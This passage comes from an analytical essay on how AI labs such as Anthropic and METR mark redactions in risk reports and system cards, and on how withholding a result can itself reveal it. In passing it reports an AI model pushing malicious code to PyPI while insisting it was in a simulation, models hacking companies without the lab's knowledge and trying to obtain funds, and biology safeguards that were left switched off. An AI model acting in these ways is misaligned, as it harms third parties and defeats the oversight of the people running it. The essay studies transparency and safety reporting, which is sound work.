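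Readers associate black bars with secrecy, so they may well trust a page without them more than they should. Anthropic could have prevented this with a sentence in the chapter saying which conclusions depended on unpublished evidence and why it was unpublished. Its commitment to disclose each redaction doesn't obviously require that, because evidence left out of the text from the start was never redacted.

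Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic did mark some removals. The table of contents lists Appendix 7.7 as "[Appendix redacted]" in place of its title. The same words appear on the appendix's page, where a footnote gives only a general reason, "public safety considerations". The next appendix begins on the same page, so the page numbers don't show how long the missing one was.

Anthropic left the sentence around another redaction in place, so readers can tell what the missing content concerned. The sentence, in a list of security controls, describes a rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights, and a footnote says that some content there was removed for public safety. Anthropic used almost the same wording for the other notice, but readers can't tell what that removed content concerned.

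The numbering also has two inconsistencies. A passage on security monitoring refers readers to Appendix 7.12 for details of weight security, but the appendices end at 7.9 and weight security is in 7.8. In the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, the section numbers jump from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. Both are probably leftovers from drafting, but an unmarked removal would look the same. An outside reader of the full text could settle the question by confirming that every removal is marked, as METR did for the pilot.

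### Claude Mythos Preview: naming the best evidence but not showing it

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave nearly the same general reasons for redactions as in the pilot, but was vaguer about who would check them. The pilot had named METR as a reviewer with access to all the removed text. In the new report, Anthropic promised to give "some external reviewers" access and ask them to comment. This is a weaker assurance because readers couldn't know on publication day who the reviewers were or whether any of them would object.

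Anthropic said more about the evidence behind another claim. Mythos Preview was a large jump over earlier models, which raised the question of whether AI had helped to build it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The company said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI gave no significant help. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to back up in public, because describing the advance would reveal sensitive research.

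This notice is one of the few that rank the hidden evidence against the published evidence. According to the notice, the published evidence is the weaker part of the case, so readers can give it the right amount of weight. They can't use the notice to check the claim, though, and people asked whether their own work was responsible for a success may overstate their part.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model contains a different sort of record, a changelog, which labs could adapt for redactions. The changelog is dated the day after publication and lists corrections the company had made. For example, Anthropic had removed a quotation from Section 7.9 because the words came from Claude Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, and had corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. The entry about the quotation gives the place, the operation and the reason, which are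 three of the ten fields in a full transformation record. Anthropic could use the same format to list what it changed before publication, with less detail where the detail is dangerous.

### Leaving without a trace

METR's multi-company report of May 2026 included a redaction statement, but a participating company could also withdraw without this being disclosed, a problem that marking redactions in the text can't solve.

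Suppose five companies take part in such an exercise, and the one with the most alarming results withdraws. The published report covers the other four and doesn't name the fifth. Even if it clearly notes every redaction, readers will get too favourable a picture of the industry, because the withdrawal removed more than any redaction would have, including the most alarming results.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies leave unannounced, since they may be more willing to let outsiders in if backing out won't hurt their reputation. It is also difficult to disclose that a company left without revealing which one. If the report says that five companies joined and four remained, readers could probably guess which one left, because there are so few leading developers. Statisticians face the same problem when a table cell has too few contributors. The safest notice is a statement in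 every report that companies may leave unannounced, whether or not any has. Readers won't learn what is missing, but they will know not to treat the companies in the report as a fair sample.

### The incident missing from the August 2026 report

In August 2026 Anthropic published an objection by one of its own models to a redaction the company had made. While preparing its August risk report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It first acknowledged the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models, then called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful.

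The review also made three criticisms, one of which was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence". In this report's terms, Claude was recommending generalisation instead of suppression.

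Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report without the redacted incident. It said two of the criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but neither was about the redaction.

Claude's praise for the report is weak evidence, because Anthropic trained the model and 24 minutes is a short time even for a fast reviewer. Its objection counts for more, since it went against the company's decision and Claude had wide access to the internal record. Readers also learn more from the objection than they would have from a redaction mark. They now know that the missing item is an incident, that it bears on alignment, and that one reviewer thought it was important and that a safer version was possible. Claude may have been wrong about the safer version. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what happened, but Anthropic could explain why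 even an abstract account would be harmful.

Commentators have had to decide how much to trust the rest of the document. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much new and sometimes alarming information Anthropic had volunteered, and called the report a moderately positive update, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". His judgment depends heavily on that condition. Anthropic published Claude's complaint about the redacted incident, so that omission wasn't silent. But it does show that the company is willing to leave out what a reviewer considers some of the most informative evidence it has.

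### METR's November assessment

By the autumn, METR was writing its own assessments from Anthropic's confidential data, which reversed the usual roles. The agreement gave METR the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the assessments and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In effect, this guaranteed two fields of the transformation record, existence and effect on the conclusions, before anyone knew what the findings would be.

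In its review of the August report's chapter on automated research, METR said it had described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more of METR's longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its rivals move faster.

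METR had very broad access. Its list, which Mowshowitz quotes, included metrics on several stages of training, the computing power used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that this table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

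Other evaluators should copy METR's table of the evidence. It shows readers how much of the whole case they can inspect, whereas a note at each gap shows only that something is missing from a particular paragraph. The table also lists evidence that METR might otherwise have left out of the text altogether.

METR acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe clearly in the table without revealing the information that Anthropic had asked it to remove, so it had to keep those descriptions vague. The table has an entry for every important gap, but readers can't always tell from an entry precisely what kind of evidence is missing.

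Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. That may be so, but according to METR's summary, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. A reader who could see all of it might become more worried, less worried, or less certain.

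According to Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is about as important as any finding in the document, since it concerns future progress. Mowshowitz notes with regret that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so the public has METR's conclusion but not the reasoning that other researchers would want to challenge.

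Anthropic's policy on redactions doesn't apply to METR's reports, but if it did, the November assessment would probably count as "significantly redacted".

### The House of Commons asks for the full text

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted assessment and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

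The committee answered the same day. Byrne (2026) acknowledged the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that it could still be shown to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument. White's letter explains why Anthropic doesn't want rival developers to read the full assessment, but not how they could read it if a committee kept the text confidential. Anthropic could argue that parliamentary committees leak, or that members and staff couldn't store the document securely enough. Either might be a serious objection, but Anthropic doesn't raise them in the letter. In the United States, Mowshowitz has urged Congress to go further and subpoena the full report, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper.

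The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's stated reason is commercial or about safety. Information that "could accelerate other AI developers" is a trade secret, and hiding it protects the company's lead. But Anthropic has also called for the whole industry to slow down, and for a company that believes progress is dangerously fast, keeping methods from rivals is also a safety measure. Byrne sees the reason as commercial, and wrote that it reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. An outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction, because both would lead the company to remove the same passage. The reason would be easier to assess if Anthropic had said which redactions it would still make without a commercial interest in them.

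### Biology and cyberattacks

None of METR's comments on these redactions concerns a biological or cyber capability score. The pilot sabotage report explicitly excluded threats in which people use a model to do harm, and the later reviews deal with sabotage or automated research. The redacted passages were mostly commercial or technical, so METR could describe them as "details of how Anthropic trains its models" at little risk. These reviews have not yet shown that the same approach works for a redacted answer about a pathogen, where even naming the topic may be hazardous.

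Anthropic has disclosed a failure of its biology safeguards in detail. The Next Web reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A model that Anthropic later used to search the conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming by others, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

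Readers can follow the search from 133 million exchanges down to 62 transcripts, which is far more useful than a bare assurance that nothing bad happened. However, the report gives no exact count of the potentially dual-use conversations that staff also found, only a "handful". The wording may be casual rather than deliberately vague, but an exact count would have completed the series of figures and been of little use to an attacker.

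Anthropic could disclose this much because it had already closed the gap, and because the figures describe a safeguard rather than the model's capabilities. It said it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed that it had changed a published finding. It had not considered the feedback platforms in its February report, and it now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. This correction is more useful to a reader comparing the reports than a revised rating with no explanation would be.

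Its disclosure about the capability itself was much less detailed. On novel biological and chemical weapons, the report says that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the company's threshold. Anthropic had changed that threshold between reports, from AI that could "significantly help" such actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A reader who saw only "threshold not met" in both reports would miss the change. When a lab changes a threshold between reports, it should give the result against both the old and new versions. This report comes close to doing so, since "may provide significant uplift" sounds very much like the old test.

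Labs usually withhold transcripts of cyberattacks, but Anthropic has published at least one. It shows Claude Mythos 5 working hard to plant malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the packages Python programmers use. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on the company's analysis. It was most concerned about the model's conduct, particularly its repeated statements that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A summary would have been less useful because researchers need the model's exact words to study whether it believed those statements.

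In a letter on 10 August, US lawmakers complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs from three incidents in which its models hacked companies without its knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the same office lists questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully. The lawmakers wanted to know how a model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. They also asked which period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones.

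Readers can't conclude much from the exact number of runs without knowing whether it covers every run Anthropic had ever conducted or only a selected part of them. Three incidents would be more reassuring if it covered every run. Disclosing the missing facts would not obviously help an attacker.

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raises a similar question about capability scores. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms another of its models, Claude Opus 5, on almost all the cyber evaluations "we report in this system card", and names four of them. The qualification is honest because it limits the claim to published tests, but it leaves open whether Anthropic ran other tests and withheld the results. Anthropic could answer this without revealing any scores by stating how many cyber evaluations it ran and how many it reported.

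## When does the decision to withhold reveal the result?

If a lab says that it ran ten cyber evaluations and reported eight, readers will guess the results of the other two. A lab has more reason to withhold a worrying result than a reassuring one, so a notice that a result was withheld is evidence about that result, even if it gives no details.

Readers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much a notice reveals. Suppose they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model reached the alarm level in area B with its safeguards off. They also think the lab withholds the score 90 per cent of the time when a model reaches that level and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't. Out of 100 such models, 20 would reach the alarm level, and the lab would withhold 18 of their scores. The other 80 would fall short, and the lab would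 withhold 8 of theirs. Of the 26 notices, 18 would be about models that reached the alarm level, so a reader who sees a notice should raise the estimate from 20 per cent to 69 per cent.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

odds after the notice = odds before × Pr(notice | reached) / Pr(notice | not reached)

A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the notice raises the odds to 9 to 4, a chance of about 69 per cent. If the lab instead withholds every area B score under a rule it fixed before testing, the notice is equally likely whatever the score, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

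A lab that prefers to judge each case can make withholding less revealing by also withholding some harmless results at random. This works, but readers lose many results that would have been safe to publish.

| Policy | Chance that the model reached the alarm level, given a notice | Scores withheld out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each case | 69% | 26 |
| Also withhold a random 30% of the rest | 39% | 48 |
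| Also withhold a random 70% of the rest | 25% | 78 |
| Withhold the whole category | 20% | 100 |

The lab also must make only one random draw for each score. If it draws separately for the system card and the risk report, and the score is left out of both, the chance rises from 39 to 56 per cent, because two omissions are less likely than one to happen by luck.

Readers don't know the 90 and the 10, so they have to estimate them from the lab's record and incentives. Economists have studied how much readers can infer this way.

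### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can label a box with the exact number, label it "at least" some number, or say nothing, but can't lie. Buyers who see no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by printing the true number.

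A lab that wants its model to look safe is in the same position, except that lower scores are better. Suppose five labs each have a model that solved 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 tasks, and none publishes its score. Readers assume each model solved the average, 20. The labs with 0 and 10 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average of the other three is now 30, so the lab with 20 publishes, and then the lab with 30. Only the lab with 40 has not published, so everyone can work out its score.

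Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A reader who followed Grossman would have concluded that the true figure was only just under 2, because a company with a figure of 1.4 could have said "not yet by a factor of 1.5". That would have been a good guess, given METR's later figure of 1.97. But the reasoning fails if a company always compares its figure with the policy threshold, since it would then have used the same words at 1.4.

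*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal any of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer uses a strategy of "extreme skepticism" and the salesman discloses everything. In a variation where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. A reader who applied this to the lab with ten cyber evaluations would assume that the missing two were at least as worrying as the most worrying of the eight reported.

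The argument needs several premises, and they don't all hold for AI labs:

- **The sender can't lie, and others can check what it says.** Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. An exact score on a public benchmark is like the diamond. "No meaningful uplift" is closer to the doctor's claim.
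- **Readers know what the sender wants them to believe.** A lab wants regulators to think that its model is safe and customers to think that it is capable. The two often go together in cybersecurity, where a high score can be an advertisement. In biology, a lab usually has less to gain from a high score.
- **Readers know that the sender has the information.** Milgrom points out that the buyer in the model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card usually can't.
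- **Disclosure costs nothing.** This is false for any result that could help someone do harm.
- **Readers are as suspicious as the theory requires.**

The last three premises matter most here, because a notice of withholding affects each of them.

### Costs and uncertainty

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure itself harms the discloser, for example by helping competitors. Suppose every score from 0 to 40 is equally likely, and publishing an exact score hurts the lab as much as if its model appeared to solve 4 more tasks. The lab then publishes scores below 32 and withholds the rest. At 32, publishing and withholding hurt it equally, because readers assume a withheld score is 36 on average, which is 4 more.

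In this case a blank no longer means the worst possible score. With a cost of 12 tasks, the lab withholds every score above 16, and a third of that range is below the alarm level of 24. But a blank still raises the chance that the model reached the alarm level from 40 per cent to 67 per cent.

A lab's reason for withholding a score hides the score only if publishing would do about the same harm whatever the score was. Trade secrecy nearly meets this condition, because revealing a training method harms a lab about as much whether or not the model is dangerous. A lab that cites misuse risk, however, hints that its score was high, because publishing a low score, such as 2 out of 40, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

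Ronald Dye's 1985 model changes a different premise by assuming that readers don't know whether the sender has any information. Suppose again that there are 100 models, and that 20 would reach the alarm level if tested. The lab tests half of them, publishes the 40 reassuring scores and says nothing about the 10 worrying ones or the 50 models it didn't test. Of the 60 models without a published score, 20 would reach the alarm level, so silence about a model raises the chance that it would do so only from 20 to 33 per cent.

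As testing becomes routine, a missing score becomes stronger evidence of a dangerous result. If the lab tests 90 of the 100 models, only 28 have no published score, and 20 of those (71 per cent) would reach the alarm level.

An honest notice removes this cover. If the lab that tested half its models marks the 10 withheld scores as "withheld" and the other 50 as "not tested", readers know that all 10 reached the alarm level. Statisticians' codes for missing values help honest readers, but an intruder can also use them to identify bad results whenever the lab withholds only those. The lab can fix this by changing which results it withholds, while keeping the codes.

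It would be a mistake for a lab that withholds a result to pass itself off as one that never ran the test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, which studies listeners who know neither the facts nor how much the speaker knows, discusses the testimony of the former US attorney general Alberto Gonzales. The paper notes that feigning ignorance is no defence to perjury, so pretending not to know may have carried more legal risk than disclosure. A lab would take a similar risk under California's ban on misleading statements if it falsely said it hadn't run a test, but not if it declined to give the score.

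### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

Many readers are less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling worked perfectly, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would take silence to mean 1.

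Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when senders reported nothing, at least until they got repeated feedback.

Readers of system cards get very little feedback. A player in an experiment can learn the secret number after each round and adjust, but a lab that withholds a score doesn't usually reveal it soon afterward, so the public will probably go on underestimating how much a missing score reveals. The intruder a lab worries about most is more likely to be a specialist who has read all its system cards and knows which scores usually appear. Selective withholding may therefore mislead the public without hiding the result from the intruder.

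A notice at least prompts ordinary readers to ask why something is missing, which narrows the gap between the two. The notice also makes it more important that the lab's choice of what to withhold doesn't depend on the results.

### Refusals that answer the question

Computer scientists met the same problem in databases that answer questions about groups while protecting individuals. A program called an auditor checks each new question and refuses to answer if the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's value. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example by the cryptographer Kobbi Nissim in which the refusal itself reveals everyone's value.

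An auditor refuses to answer a question only if the answer would let the user work out the value of any of three secret numbers. The user asks for their sum, and the auditor answers 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the user wouldn't know which of the three it was, so the auditor would answer. The auditor would refuse only if the largest were 5, because three numbers that add up to 15 and don't exceed 5 must all be 5. The user therefore learns all three numbers from the refusal.

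A refusal can also reveal information when combined with a later answer. In another example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a number to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and the auditor refuses, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers, and the auditor answers 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third lies between 49 and 50.

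In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as the remedy. An auditor is simulatable if someone who can't see the data could predict every refusal from the questions so far and the answers already given. Its refusals therefore reveal nothing new. In the example with the sum of 15, the auditor must refuse to give the largest number whatever the three numbers are, since all three might be 5.

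However, the auditor refuses many questions it could safely have answered. If the numbers had been 2, 6 and 7, the user could have learned that the largest was 7 without being able to tell which of the three it was. Later work has tried to recover some of this lost information. For instance, *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a method that handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other summaries without leaking information through refusals.

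A lab can test whether its choice of what to withhold will reveal results. It gives a colleague everything the public can see, along with the lab's rules for withholding, but none of the unpublished results. The colleague then predicts which cells of the next table the lab will withhold. If the colleague gets them all right, the choice of cells reveals nothing beyond what is already public. If the colleague needs to know a score to predict whether it will be withheld, the choice will reveal something about that score.

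Labs should apply the same test to press questions. Suppose a spokesperson says "no" when asked whether the model reached the alarm level in areas A and C, but "we don't comment on individual areas" when asked about area B. That refusal reveals that the model reached the alarm level in area B.

### The trouble with hiding as little as possible

When a publisher is known to hide only what it needs to, hiding a result reveals that the result needed hiding. This is a drawback of a principle that most people would support, that freedom-of-information law is built on, and that benefits honest readers.

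*Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* (Wong, Fu and colleagues, 2007) shows how an attacker can use this. In its example, a table holds seven medical records, two from people with one combination of birth date, postcode and sex, and five from people with another. The publisher's rule is that no more than half the records in any group may show HIV. If each group contained one HIV record, the publisher would release the table unchanged. Instead, both HIV records are in the group of two, so the publisher merges the groups and releases seven records that can't be told apart by birth date, postcode or sex, two of them with HIV.

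The merged table satisfies the rule, since two in seven is less than half. But an attacker with a voter list knows that the original groups had two and five members. The group of five can't have broken the rule, because even with both HIV records it would have had only two in five. The publisher wouldn't have merged the groups unless one of them had broken the rule, so the group of two must have broken it, and both of its members have HIV. The attacker can name them from the voter list.

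A lab would make the same mistake if it merged two areas only when one of them reached the alarm level. In the earlier table, areas A and B had a merged score of 43 out of 80. That score alone could come from 21 in one area and 22 in the other, both below the alarm level of 24. But a reader who knows when the lab merges areas can rule this out and work out that one area must have scored 24 to 40 and the other 3 to 19.

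In Wong and colleagues' defence, the publisher first merges records until each group is large enough, without looking at the sensitive column, and then takes some further precautions. Because the merging doesn't depend on who is ill, it can't reveal who is ill. In their experiments, the defence took little computing time and lost about as much information as an existing method. They compare the problem to a timing attack in cryptography, in which an attacker learns about a secret key by measuring how long a calculation takes. An extreme defence against timing attacks is to make every calculation take as long as the slowest one.

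Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that ignoring the sensitive column isn't always enough, because the other columns can leak too. In one of Cohen's examples, a publisher has data on whether four people are old and whether they are rich. Each published row must match at least one other row, and the publisher blanks as little as possible:

| | Old | Rich |
|---|---|---|
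| Person 1 | Yes | (blank) |
| Person 2 | No | No |
| Person 3 | Yes | (blank) |
| Person 4 | No | No |

If persons 1 and 3 had both been rich, or if neither had been, their rows would already have matched and the publisher wouldn't have needed the blanks. So exactly one of them is rich, although the table contains nothing about either person's wealth. Cohen summarizes this as "minimality leaks information".

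Cohen proves a general version for methods that replace values with broader categories from a fixed hierarchy, such as city, state and country, and never generalise more than necessary. For every such method, there are datasets where an attacker who knows the hierarchy and the general distribution of the data can undo much of the generalisation. In one rather contrived construction, the attacker recovers every value in every record with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Another construction uses ordinary clustered data and still exposes a constant fraction of the records.

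The theorems don't show that every dataset is vulnerable. Cohen left tests on actual software for later and knew of no free package that guarantees minimal generalisation. The simple tables are more useful to a lab than the theorems, because someone with a spreadsheet can easily repeat the mistake the tables illustrate.

The band "16 to 31" for area B is evenly balanced around the alarm level. If the lab's rule is to print the narrowest evenly balanced band that contains the true score, it would have printed "17 to 30" for a score of 30 and "20 to 27" for a score of 20. A reader who works out the rule knows that the true score is always at one end of the band, so it is either 16 or 31. If the previous model solved 20 tasks, the reader will choose 31, which is correct.

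This problem is more dangerous in transcripts. Suppose a model gives ten steps of a laboratory protocol, six right and four wrong. If an editor removes only the six correct steps because the mistakes seem harmless, the gaps show a malicious reader which parts the model got right, and the visible mistakes show what to avoid. The lab should therefore remove all ten steps. Honest readers then lose the mistakes, which were good evidence that the model wasn't reliable. The lab can replace some of that evidence by publishing a grade for the whole answer, if it publishes grades for every answer of the same kind.

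### Fixing the rule before testing

Of the remedies in the first table, only a rule fixed before testing leaves readers' estimate unchanged. The rule must select scores by subject and test condition, as the sensitivity rule for the three-area table does. A lab can also write "We withhold results that could assist misuse" in advance, but applying that rule requires looking at the result, so a notice under it reveals as much as a case-by-case judgement.

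Withholding an item under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers can reveal the result, because the audience for some items depends on what the evaluation found. If a lab normally publishes one of these items and leaves it out once, a reader who knows the tiers can probably guess that the result was the reason.

Based on the earlier numbers, a lab that withholds the whole category gives up the 74 scores out of 100 that it would publish if it judged each case. Most of these scores are reassuring, so the lab loses good publicity and safety researchers lose a series of results that they could have compared over time.

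The lab will be tempted to make exceptions for reassuring results. If it keeps withholding every score that reached the alarm level but releases half of those that didn't, the chance that a withheld score reached that level rises from 20 to 33 per cent. If it releases all of those that didn't, every notice reveals that the model reached the alarm level. Even one exception also casts suspicion on later models, because readers will wonder why the lab didn't make another. A lab that doubts it can resist should choose a smaller category of results to withhold and make no exceptions.

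Even a well-drafted rule for withholding results can reveal a result through its timing. Labs often test early versions of a model during training, so a rule adopted a week before the final evaluation may depend on how those versions performed. If a lab has always published area B scores and announces in September that it will stop, it gives readers reason to suspect that a recent result prompted the change. It is better for the lab to adopt the rule when it designs the test and deposit a dated copy with someone outside the company. If the lab is changing an existing practice, it could delay the change until after the next model.

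No list of categories fixed in advance will cover every dangerous result. If a model does something dangerous that nobody thought to test for, the lab has to decide after seeing the result whether to withhold it, so any notice will suggest that the lab found something serious. The lab may be able to do no better than say that it found one unexpected result outside its fixed categories. It should do this only when knowing that the problem exists would help an attacker much less than knowing the details.

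### The same notice in every report

A lab can also print the same notice in every model's report, whether or not it has withheld anything: "We may omit results that could help someone cause harm. This notice appears in all our reports." Such a notice reveals nothing about a particular case, and neither does a standing warning that companies may leave a joint evaluation unannounced.

A lab has to explain its redactions in the same words even when the concern is serious and California would accept a shorter explanation. If the lab usually writes two sentences and once writes only "public safety", readers can infer that the case was unusual. They can infer the same from the number and length of redactions, so the lab might put all withheld results of a given kind in an appendix with the same title and notice every time.

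A standing notice protects only results that readers didn't expect to see. If every earlier system card had a row for area B and this one doesn't, the missing row reveals that a result was withheld, however the notice is worded. A standing notice therefore needs a fixed table layout.

The standing notice doesn't tell honest readers whether anything was withheld, which is the most basic field of the transformation record. They learn only that something may be missing, which they would have guessed anyway, and they stop reading a paragraph that never changes. The notice alone also wouldn't meet Anthropic's commitment to disclose each redaction. A lab can keep more of the information by combining the notice with fixed categories. If it marks area B as withheld in every report, readers know that a score exists but can't infer from the mark how high it was.

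### Refusing to confirm or deny

The most secretive remedy is the Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny that a record exists. The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976, a federal appeals court accepted that an agency could respond this way, but required the CIA to justify its position publicly in as much detail as possible.

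For a lab, the equivalent is "We neither confirm nor deny that we tested the model on this pathogen." This answer restores the uncertainty in Dye's model, in which silence might mean that there is no result. The lab has to give the same answer when it hasn't run the test. If it says "we did not test that" about four pathogens and refuses to comment on the fifth, the refusal reveals that it tested the fifth.

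Refusing to confirm that a test exists is also useless once readers know about the test. A lab can't plausibly refuse to confirm that it assesses biological risk when it has promised an assessment in its safety policy and California requires a summary of one. An engineer can also reveal that a test exists by mentioning it at a conference.

This remedy harms honest readers more than any other, because they can't tell a careful lab from one that never ran the test, and they have no particular omission to challenge. A lab should use it only for narrow facts whose existence is dangerous to reveal, such as whether it has found an unfixed way around a named safeguard. The lab should never use it for the threshold determination, which outsiders need in order to check whether the lab is following its own policy.

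### When the leak matters

Often a lab doesn't need to stop readers from inferring that a model reached the alarm level, because they already know. If the lab has announced that the model reached that level in area B, readers learn nothing more about this from a notice that the exact score was withheld or altered. The same is true if the lab's policy requires stronger safeguards at that level and the lab has publicly switched them on. Hiding that the model reached the level would then keep nothing from an attacker who has noticed the new refusals.

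Even then, some information can leak. If the lab publishes exact scores up to 35 and withholds only higher ones, a notice still reveals that the model's score was nearly perfect. So the lab should still decide in advance which exact scores to withhold, though a mistake now does much less harm.

The case for announcing a crossing is weaker when the announcement gives an attacker something to act on before the lab can respond. Revealing that an unreleased model has reached the alarm level makes its weights more attractive to thieves, so the lab may reasonably want to improve its security first. If the weights are already public, an attacker can use the information at once, and the lab can't add safeguards to copies that people have downloaded. But anyone with the weights can also run the tests, so secrecy may not delay attackers for long, and it leaves defenders without a warning. An unfixed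 jailbreak is a better reason for delay, because the lab may need only a few weeks to fix it.

How much a notice reveals also depends on its detail. A notice that points to one technique helps an attacker more than "This model could help with some biological attacks," because it leaves far fewer possibilities to search. Suppose a lab tests five areas, announces that the model reached the alarm level in one of them, and wants to keep that area secret. If it publishes the four lower scores and marks the fifth as withheld, anyone can see which area it was. To keep the area secret, the lab has to withhold all five scores, including four that would have been harmless on their own.

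## When do the details in a notice identify what was withheld?

A notice can identify a withheld item without naming it if the details fit only that item. Suppose a lab writes that it left out "one technique in area B, which an outside partner found in March". A reader who knows what that partner works on may be able to name the technique. This is reidentification, in which an intruder links a blank or vague entry to the specific item it stands for. That item could be a biological agent, an attack technique, a software flaw, a test site or an incident.

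The word comes from research on personal data, where an intruder puts a name to an anonymous record. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes doing this with a birth date, sex and postcode. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers the medical records of state employees without their names. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for 20 dollars. Six people on it, including Governor William Weld, had the same birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postcode, so the medical record that matched all three details was his.

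### Counting the candidates

Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying details in a released table to appear in at least *k* rows. If *k* is 5, an intruder who knows someone's birth date, sex and postcode finds at least five matching records. A lab's notice usually can't meet this definition, because it describes a single item and there are no other rows to hide it among. Sweeney's broader idea of a k-map fits better, because it requires the released details to match at least *k* things in the outside world. For a notice, these are the candidates, meaning everything a reader thinks the withheld item could be.

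In a hypothetical case, a tester gets past a model's safeguards, and the lab withholds the technique. A well-informed reader can list 60 techniques the tester might have used.

| Detail added to the notice | Candidates left | Bits given away |
|---|---|---|
| "We withheld one technique" | 60 | 0 |
| Its category | 12 | 2.3 |
| The test condition | 4 | 1.6 |
| The partner's name and the date | 1 | 2.0 |

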